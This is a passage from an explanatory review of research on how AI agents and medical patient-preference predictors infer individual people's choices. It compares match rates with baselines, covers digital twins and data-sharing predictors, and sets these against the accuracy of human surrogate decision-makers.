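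When no such data exist, Arcanjo and colleagues get the prior from a language model. In one test, the model reads a short profile of a traveller in Switzerland and estimates how many francs that person would pay to save an hour. The researchers turn this estimate into a prior, then update it with Bayes' rule as real choices come in.

When scored on the accuracy of its probabilities, the resulting prior did about as well as a survey of 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. On most datasets the model did almost as well without the profile, so it mainly contributed general knowledge about the kind of decision. The ranges it gave for its estimates were also far too narrow. In tests on the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the prior adapted to new choices as quickly as one with a fixed, wide spread.

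*Collaborative filtering* borrows more than a starting point. It uses other people's choices to learn the ways in which tastes vary, then places the new person among them. In Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a person's score for an option is a weighted sum of features:

score = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ.

The system learns the features *φ* from many people's comparisons between pairs of answers. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights *w*, using the two-option logit model. In tests with simulated people, 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the system to someone new. *LoRe* (2025) similarly combines a small set of basic scoring functions in different proportions for each person. For a new person, *CoPL* (2025) finds earlier users with similar preferences and combines their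 numerical profiles, which avoids the fitting step.

These methods assume that a new person's tastes are a mixture of tastes the system has learned from other people. Suppose the traveller refuses to fly with one airline, but none of the learned features distinguishes that airline from others. The system has to attribute the refusals to something it can represent, such as price or departure time, and may then reject flights on other airlines that the traveller would accept.

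Collecting more choices from the same people doesn't necessarily fix this. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a system's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. The limit shrinks to zero as the number of people grows, but not when the same number of people each make more comparisons.

The training data must also show which comparisons came from the same person. When Barreto and colleagues learned the features from pooled data without this information, fitting personal weights afterwards gave about the same accuracy as no personalisation.

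### Putting the record in a prompt

In the simplest method, the agent puts the person's past choices into a language model's prompt, followed by the new menu, and asks which option the person would choose. This requires no explicit utility function. It is a form of *in-context learning*, in which the model uses examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The method assumes that training has taught the model to infer preferences from a few examples and to give those examples the right weight.

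Unlike in the flight calculation, nobody can look up the language model's prior or sensitivity, but researchers can infer the trade-offs it makes by fitting a logit model to its choices. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, using 240 choices between pairs of hotel rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They compared the models' choices when the prompt gave no information about the guest with their choices when it included one or three of the guest's earlier choices.

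Three earlier choices of the more expensive room multiplied the models' implied willingness to pay for access to the hotel's club by 6.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.5 for GPT-4o and about 10 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The lowest resulting value was above HK$8,000 a night, more than two and a half times the price of the most expensive room. Three such bookings might show that a guest values comfort, but they can't show that the guest would pay that much for the club.

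The direction of the effect also varied between models. When Reusens and colleagues used a single, clear example of a guest choosing the cheaper room, Llama's and Gemini's values for every feature fell, but GPT-4o's rose for all but one. Wording also affected the values. With no information about the guest, Llama's value for club access fell by more than half when the researchers removed a description of the club's breakfast and cocktails.

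Language models can also learn too little from a record. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models by having them recommend flights to simulated travellers over five rounds and giving them the correct answer after each round. Most of the models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, improved little after the first round. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that without specific training, models often default to simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

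Qiu and colleagues improved three smaller models by training them to imitate a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. The program started with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely, and updated their probabilities after each choice a traveller made. Its early recommendations were often wrong, yet imitating them worked better than training on the travellers' actual choices. The researchers had expected this because they thought imitating the program's best guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain when it had little evidence.

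*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained models were still too decisive, putting more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian program did. For this comparison, the paper set the program's sensitivity to 4. Raising sensitivity from 1 to 4 turns a 60–40 split between two flights into roughly 84–16, so an agent that used such a model's probabilities without adjusting them could treat a close call as a clear preference.

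## How accurately do AI systems predict a person's next decision?

To test a predictor, researchers hide some of a person's decisions from it and have it predict them. The share it gets right is the *match rate*. A predictor can have a high match rate without having learned anything about the person. If nine travellers in ten would pay $10 extra for a direct flight, a program that always predicts the direct flight will be right 90 per cent of the time without seeing any bookings. A match rate is therefore more useful when compared with that of a *baseline without history*, a predictor that sees the decision to be made but nothing about the person.

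Three studies allow such a comparison. Ellis and Huang predicted choices between lotteries. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) predicted which personal data people would let an agent share. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) predicted people's answers in new surveys and experiments.

| Study | With the person's record | Without it |
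|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | 74% | 65% |
| Wu and colleagues | 85.1% | 66.9% |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.748 | 0.734 |

The last row measures how close each prediction came, not how often it was exactly right, so its scores aren't comparable with the others.

### Choices between lotteries

Ellis and Huang analysed the choices of 267 American adults. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Their bonus could depend on what an agent chose, so they had a reason to write a good prompt. Next they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions.

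The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that saw only the 13 earlier choices matched 74 per cent of the new ones, and one that saw only the written prompt matched 71 per cent. An agent with no information about the person matched 65 per cent. Compared with having no information, seeing the earlier choices therefore added about one correct prediction over 13 decisions.

A standard economic model matched 75 per cent of decisions, which was not statistically different from the agent's 74 per cent. The model combined the logit formula with a measure of how much the person dislikes risk, estimated from the same 13 choices.

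The averages also include some questions that almost anyone could predict.

| Type of question | Number | Agent given choices | Agent given prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one lottery is clearly better or pays much more on average | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Hard: the average payouts are closer and there is no obvious rule of thumb | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Behavioural: designed to reveal Allais-type patterns | 6 | 70% | 66% |

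Without the two easy questions, the agent given choices would have matched just under 70 per cent.

Easy questions were also less useful as evidence, presumably because a choice reveals something about a person only if other people might have chosen differently. An agent that saw two of a person's easy choices matched 68 per cent, which was still worse than the prompt. Two hard or two behavioural choices equalled the prompt, and further choices helped less and less.

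Allais-type patterns, named after the French economist Maurice Allais, are patterns of choice that violate expected utility theory, which weights the utility of each payout by its probability. For example, someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which under the theory shouldn't change the person's preference.

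Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals per person, in either direction. With each additional reversal, the match rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent given the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the agent given choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. The gap may arise because the preferences behind these reversals are harder to put into words, whereas choices reflect them automatically.

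Words can convey the information, since the match rate was 73 per cent when Claude wrote the prompts from the same 13 choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The choices worked better for 46 per cent and the prompt for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. When they had to pick one agent to act for them, only 56 per cent of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. If a system has both a prompt and a choice record, testing each on the person's past decisions would probably work better than asking the person which one to trust.

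A system that checks an agent's actions also can't rely on the language model to settle conflicts between a person's prompt and their past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, a Claude agent given both followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time, and a GPT-5.4 agent did so 49 per cent of the time. The study's main results were nevertheless similar with both models.

### Permission to share data

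Wu and colleagues asked 205 American adults to imagine training a personal assistant. The assistant might need a passport number to book a trip, or a list of favourite films to recommend a new one. For each item, people could answer "always share", "never share", or give a yes or no that applied only to that occasion.

The predictor used OpenAI's o3-mini model. Its prompt included the person's earlier decisions, some demographic facts, their attitudes to privacy and AI, and collaborative-filtering predictions based on other participants' decisions. The researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, and excluded people who had given such answers in fewer than five scenarios. This left 181 people and 7,563 decisions.

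The predictor got 85.1 per cent of the 7,563 cases right. Without the person's earlier decisions it got 66.9 per cent, even though it still had their demographics and attitudes. People had agreed to share in 5,244 of the cases, so a program that always predicted yes would have scored 69 per cent, 16 points below the predictor with earlier decisions included.

Always saying yes would share everything people wanted to keep private, so false grants and false refusals need separate figures. A false grant shares something the person would never share, and a false refusal withholds something they would always share. The table shows how often each error happened as the predictor received more of a person's history.

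| Earlier scenarios in the history | False grants, as a share of "never" answers | False refusals, as a share of "always" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The ranges overlap because each row uses a fixed fraction of each person's history, and the histories varied in length. The first few scenarios removed most of the avoidable false refusals, while false grants fell more steadily. Even with the full history, the predictor would have shared about 350 of the 2,319 items that people had said never to share.

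In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, a longer history helped agents infer preferences and avoid needless questions, but it did not help them recognise what the history left unresolved.

Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when Wu and colleagues counted only predictions in which the model reported high confidence. *Coverage*, the share of decisions that the system settles itself, was then 25.9 per cent, so people would have had to make the other three-quarters. The higher accuracy score also needs its own baseline, because a program that always predicted yes might have scored well too if the confident predictions were mostly about data that nearly everyone shares.

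Prediction would probably be harder in real use than in this test. For data that the task needed, people answered "always" 34 per cent of the time and "never" 11 per cent. More than half of their answers therefore applied to one occasion only, and the test excluded these. Some of the "always" answers may also be poor evidence of what people want, since people often agreed to share data that the assistant had requested but did not need.

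Accuracy varied widely between people. The predictor was right every time for 12.7 per cent of them, but its accuracy averaged 69.7 per cent for the least predictable fifth. It was right 49 per cent of the time for one person, who was generally willing to share data about travel, health and their smart home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had more examples of one group of decisions and applied the same pattern to the other.

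### Answers in new surveys and experiments

A *digital twin* in this research is a language model instructed to answer as a particular person would. Peng and colleagues built each twin by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and had the twins answer the same questions. The studies included 1,784 people, and the researchers compared 164 outcomes.

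Most answers were on a scale, so Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question. The correlation is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and about zero if there is no relationship.

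| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

By the first measure, adding hundreds of answers about a person to their age, income, politics and other demographic facts barely improved predictions. The difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant. By the second measure, the answers did help, though the correlation of 0.2 was weak.

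Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original answers, but none did much better. The highest correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero.

### Why accuracy and correlation tell different stories

Peng and colleagues give an example of two people with similar demographics who rate how little control they feel they have, on a scale from 1 to 7.

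| | Person's answer | Twin built on demographics | Twin built on 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Every twin is off by one point, so both methods are equally accurate. But only the twins built on 500 answers show that the second person feels less in control than the first. With the real answers to this question, the extra information similarly raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

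Ranking people correctly isn't enough for an agent acting for one person, because it may correctly rank a traveller as more patient than most and still book a layover three hours too long. The better ranking is still valuable, because some errors are easy to correct. In the example, the twins built on 500 answers are both one point too high, so subtracting one would make them right. No such adjustment could fix the demographic twins, which give both people the same answer. A developer would need to compare earlier predictions with what people chose to find the correction.

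When accuracy is measured by how close a prediction is to the real answer, a predictor can also score well by staying near the middle. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested how well language models reproduce the survey answers of different demographic groups. Giving every group the same central answer scored between 0.848 and 0.915, and beat the median model on every question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of people's personality questionnaires, concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals.

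Peng and colleagues' twins showed the same tendency. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from the model's answer without personal information by 17.5% of the scale, but from the real person's answer by 25.2%.

### Why earlier results looked better

Two earlier studies of digital twins reported *relative* accuracies of 85 and 88 per cent. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by how accurately people reproduce their own answers when retested. This adjustment is reasonable, because nobody should expect a model to predict people's answers better than they can reproduce them. But it raises every predictor's score, even if the predictor is no better than guessing.

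The 88 per cent comes from *Twin-2K-500* by Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), who collected the 500 answers that Peng and colleagues later used. Their twins scored 71.72 per cent, which is about 88 per cent of the 81.72 per cent that people scored when they answered the same questions again. Random guessing scored 59.17 per cent, or 72 per cent by the same ratio. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and people's own consistency is 100, the twins would score about 56. The study had no twins built on demographics alone, so it could not show how much the other answers helped.

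The 85 per cent figure comes from an early version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and includes several baselines.

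| Prediction based on | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personal information clearly helped here. The interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone and people's own consistency. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, and it did better still, at 75.2 per cent.

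Adding the interview and survey answers did not improve predictions of decisions in five economic games, in which people could earn real money and chose whether to keep it, share it or trust someone else with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the answers added. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

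One reason is that the simulated people acted too much like textbook profit-maximisers, and more information about the real person didn't correct this. Toubia and colleagues found similar uniformity in a version of the Allais problem, where every twin chose the safer lottery while the real people were split.

The correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study originally reported a much higher correlation because it compared answers across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. If nearly everyone trusts firefighters more than advertisers, a twin that reproduces this pattern will show a positive correlation across the two questions for almost anyone, even if it uses no information about that person.

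### What makes a decision predictable?

Much of the difference between these results is probably due to how closely the new decisions resemble the old ones. Ellis and Huang designed their second set of lotteries to resemble the first, and Wu and colleagues predicted further answers of the kind already in the record. Peng and colleagues used personality tests and economic questions to predict reactions to material such as a news article or a job advertisement. Park and colleagues' interviews directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more, but they contained little information that could help the model predict decisions in the economic games.

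In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) predicted 500 people's answers to 183 held-out questions from a long-running German household survey, using the same people's other answers. They found much stronger correlations than Peng and colleagues did. Their best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, with the open-weight model Gemma 4, and their best correlation was 0.590, with Qwen 3. The models and questions also differed from those in the twin study, so similarity may not explain the whole gap. Predictions kept improving as the models received more answers, but most of the improvement came from the most informative three-quarters.

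*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to checking a proposed action. Nineteen computer science researchers used an AI agent that writes reports on scientific literature. Before writing each report, the agent proposed actions such as adding a section on datasets, and the researcher ticked the ones they wanted. GPT-5 then tried to predict these selections.

Because people accepted about two-thirds of the proposals, Balepur and colleagues used a score called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected actions. Always predicting "yes" would score only about 0.40.

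| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| This person's earlier selections | 0.683 |
| The same number of selections, drawn from all users | 0.600 |
| Rules the person wrote about their ideal system | 0.603 |
| This person's earlier selections and research papers they had picked | 0.582 |
| None, with random guesses instead of GPT-5 | 0.497 |

The person's own selections helped most, and adding their chosen papers made the predictions worse. A researcher's papers show a lot about their interests, but apparently much less about what they want in a particular report.

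Five months later, 18 of the researchers went through some of their old queries again. Their new selections predicted their original ones with a score of 0.672, while GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same queries. GPT-5 may still have had room to improve, because it predicted two of the researchers poorly even though they were very consistent, with scores of 0.823 and 0.945.

People can make the same kind of decision differently depending on who they are dealing with. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), people playing games with AI agents cooperated at different rates depending on the agent's personality. A record of how someone deals with one airline's booking agent may therefore be a poor guide to how they would deal with another's.

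Decisions are also harder to predict when people differ more. Wu and colleagues' predictor was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, which nearly everyone was willing to share, but only 59.1 per cent of the time about payment details, where people disagreed. It refused 87.5 per cent of the requests for payment details that people would have allowed.

Predictors often score highest on decisions where a record of the person's past choices is least needed. If everyone discloses their hobbies, an agent can predict that decision without any history. A record could help much more in predicting whether someone will disclose payment details, but only if each person is consistent and the predictor can learn their pattern.

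Training a model on human behaviour may help it predict a person's decisions. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted their other answers and choices with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. All the models saw the person's record, so Chiron's lead shows the benefit of the training but not how much the record contributed.

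## How well do people predict decisions for those they know?

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to choose a treatment, doctors in most US states must turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, whose job is to decide as the patient would have. Researchers have tested for decades how often surrogates manage this, and their results provide a human baseline for the match rates of AI systems.

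### The two parts of substituted judgment

Medical ethicists call this standard *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides it into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if they had been able to decide. The second is the moral claim that the surrogate should then make that decision.

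An approval probability addresses only what the person would decide. A son may be certain that his mother would refuse dialysis and still believe that she ought to have it, and better evidence about her preferences won't resolve that disagreement.

Many people seem to have reservations about the second part. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,965 people read about seriously ill older adults and recommended what a surrogate should choose. Some of these patients had requested life-sustaining treatment in an *advance directive*, a document stating what treatment they would want. Respondents recommended life-sustaining treatment for 66.3 per cent of these patients without dementia, but for only 41 per cent of those with it. Some respondents may have doubted that the directive still held, while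 others may have understood the patient's wishes but thought that something else mattered more.

Medical ethics also ranks the evidence a surrogate should use. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), the patient's expressed wishes come first. If there are none, the surrogate infers the patient's presumed wishes from their values, remarks and earlier choices. If there is no evidence of those either, the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient.

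### How often surrogates are right

An unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate chose correctly, so most researchers give hypothetical cases to people who are well enough to answer. In one, the person imagines that they have been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine and will probably never wake. They say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and their surrogate separately predicts their answer.

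Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their systematic review of 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patient had picked were no more accurate than relatives chosen by a legal order of priority, and discussing the patient's treatment preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

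Some individual studies did link discussion to greater accuracy. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 papers and found a median accuracy of 71 per cent. In one of the studies, from 1998, the odds that a surrogate was right were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. That would raise a surrogate's accuracy from 60 per cent to about 74 per cent. But in a 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, discussion left fewer surrogates unsure without reducing their errors. Families who talk about dying may also understand each other better for other reasons, so the positive results don't show that the conversation itself helped.

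A couple can agree that neither wants to be "kept alive by machines" without deciding whether two weeks on a ventilator would count. Showing surrogates what an illness looks like may help them predict better. In an experiment that Clayton and colleagues include, all eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. The experiment had only 14 pairs, though, and only three types of care to choose from.

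Several studies have found that surrogates also often rely on their own preferences when predicting a patient's. Even someone who has known the patient for decades can do this. In one study in Clayton and colleagues' review, surrogates were less accurate when they and the patient disagreed about what quality of life would be like in the imagined condition.

### What 76.5 per cent agreement can hide

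Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 pairs of patients and their chosen surrogates in a Michigan emergency department. Each patient made four treatment decisions for an imagined stroke, though none had come in with one. The surrogates then answered the same questions, and overall their answers matched the patients' 76.5 per cent of the time.

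Much of that agreement would have occurred even if the surrogates had known nothing about the patients. One question offered a procedure to remove the blood clot instead of tPA, the standard clot-dissolving drug.

| | Patient wanted the procedure | Patient refused it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chose the procedure | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Surrogate refused it | 17 | 172 | 189 |
| Total | 19 | 181 | 200 |

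The pairs agreed in 174 of 200 cases, or 87 per cent. But 90.5 per cent of patients and 94.5 per cent of surrogates refused the procedure. If the researchers had matched each surrogate with a random patient, the pairs would still have agreed 86 per cent of the time, with both refusing in 85.5 per cent of cases (0.905 × 0.945) and both accepting in 0.5 per cent (0.095 × 0.055).

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

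kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.87 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.07.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the pairs agreed no more often than expected by chance. Here, only 2 of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure had a surrogate who chose it for them.

The table below gives the results for all four questions and how often someone would have been right by always giving the answer that most patients gave. The last two questions were about joining a clinical trial. In the adaptive trial, researchers would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better.

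| Decision | Agreement | Always giving the majority answer | Kappa | Surrogates' average certainty, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 8.4 |
| Clot removal or tPA | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 8.0 |
| Standard trial or tPA | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 7.8 |
| Adaptive trial or tPA | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 7.5 |

The majority answer beat the surrogates every time. This comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knew the majority answer in advance. It would have been easy to guess for the first question but not for the last.

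Surrogates were also much too confident. Their certainty that the patient had made the same choice fell by less than one point between the first question and the last, while their agreement with the patient fell by almost half.

Bryant and colleagues warn against relying on kappa here, because it can be very low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, even if agreement is high. They prefer Gwet's AC1, an index that assumes less agreement by chance in such cases. AC1 is 0.87 for clot removal but still only −0.01 for the adaptive trial. The choice of index depends on the question. Surrogates who are right 87 per cent of the time serve most patients well, but that figure is poor evidence that they know what their own relative wants. The comparison with the majority answer supports the same conclusion without using either index.

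### From relatives to predictors

If the majority answer does as well as a relative, doctors could consult it directly. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude version of this idea. Their rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. These cases were probably easier than those in the full review.

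In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more refined tool, the *patient preference predictor*. It would use large surveys to link people's age, religion, education and other characteristics to the treatments they say they would want, then estimate what a similar patient would choose. They suggested that doctors could use the estimate as input to a discussion, as a default that the surrogate could reject, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could overturn. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent said they would want such a tool to play a part if they were incapacitated in a car accident.

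A prediction based on similar people can miss how a particular person differs from them. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) discuss a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey might show that most young women like her would not want tube feeding to continue, while her own writing suggests that she would.

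They propose fine-tuning a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaire answers and choices between hypothetical treatments. The model would also estimate how certain the patient is and how they would want others to make the decision. For example, a patient might care more that their family decides together than which treatment it picks.

### Do the predictors work?

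In the first tests, predictors were about as accurate as relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and average accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. The demographic model's result suggests that a predictor can be more accurate than a person's partner even with very little information about that person.

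In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted 20 others with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with 5 earlier choices to 64 per cent with 10, then levelled off. The 50 patients were synthetic, with choices generated from real patients' answers, so the results are weaker evidence of how well GPT-4 would predict a particular person's choices.

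Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who support personalised predictors, cite the interview study by Park and colleagues in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* to argue that accuracy of about 85 per cent would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But this figure is a relative accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the surrogates' match rate of 68 per cent. The comparable figure from the interview study is about 69 per cent, and it is for questions about social attitudes, not resuscitation.

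### Objections to the predictors

Even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice would not be the patient's consent. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argue that writing an advance directive is itself a decision, as well as unusually good evidence of what someone would choose, just as signing a contract does more than show a willingness to be bound by it. Predicting a patient's choice from their emails involves no such decision by the patient.

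Supporters of predictors largely accept this objection, but reply that most patients have no directive and that directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Earp and colleagues add that decades of efforts to get more people to write directives have had limited success. The objection is a good reason to follow a directive over a prediction, but when a patient has no directive, it doesn't give the family a better way to decide.

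In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), Starke and Jox object that a predictor can't grasp the personal reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment is useful even if nobody knows why. They also suggest that a predictor could cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. A language model can invent a plausible reason, but a family can at least check whether the email exists and what prompted it.

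A patient's old values may also not fit their new condition. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. It replies that relatives face the same difficulty, which is true but doesn't make either prediction more reliable. Testing a predictor against hypothetical answers can't detect this problem, because the predictor may match what a healthy person says about life with severe disability even if that person would feel differently once disabled. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people close to losing capacity, comparing predictions from earlier data with what these patients say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

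Predictions based on population data can also be biased. In one US survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that applied the majority's preference to everyone would be wrong about the rest, and some cultural and religious groups are more likely to be in that minority. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues that equalising error rates between groups would not be enough, because a fair decision has to express the patient's own values and worldview.

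Personal data should help, but Starke and Jox point out that a fine-tuned language model may still reproduce the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly the personal data influences the model. Only tests on patients with unusual views can show whether that works for them.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if there is good evidence of what a patient would want, the family can use it without a personalised predictor, and if there isn't, the predictor has nothing to base a prediction on. This seems too hasty, because useful evidence may be scattered across twenty years of messages that no relative has time to read. But the argument does hold for patients who never wrote anything relevant, and a model's fluent answer could hide the lack of evidence from their families.

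### What carries over to AI agents

Like a surrogate, an agent that books flights may be confident without being accurate, or may match most of a person's choices only because most people choose the same things. Its developers should check whether it correctly predicts the decisions in which that person differs from the majority, which the surrogates in the clot-removal case rarely did.

Earp and colleagues, however, say that a medical predictor should aim at the patient's deeper values rather than the choice the patient would actually make. For example, it should recommend injections for someone who wants to live but refuses them out of a morbid fear of needles. Those same refusals would lower the predicted probability that the person would approve the injections. For an AI agent, aiming at deeper values would bring back the risk of paternalism.

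The biggest difference is that most principals can answer a question. Surrogates and medical predictors guess for patients who can no longer be asked, which is much of what justifies acting on their guesses. A traveller asleep on a plane while a fare expires is briefly in a similar position, but an agent can ask a traveller who is holding a phone. A principal can also reject or return a purchase, so an agent's developers can compare predictions with real decisions instead of hypothetical ones.

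Earp and colleagues report a medical proposal that uses this difference. A predictor could draft an advance directive for someone who still has capacity, and that person could then correct and approve it. This would save them some writing while leaving the decision to them. An agent can similarly fill in a booking and leave the traveller to confirm it.

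## Can preferences be recovered from choices at all?

The logit model in the flight example put a dollar value on flying direct and used it to predict bookings. Even if that value predicted every booking correctly, it could still be an inaccurate measure of how much the traveller prefers direct flights.

Most of the theory on this comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores what happens, and a program learns to act so that its total score is high. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. It resembles revealed preference, but it deals with sequences of decisions in which each action affects what comes next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest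 published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Every such method needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat three as standard:

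- People always take the best action.
- People follow the logit formula, so better actions are more likely.
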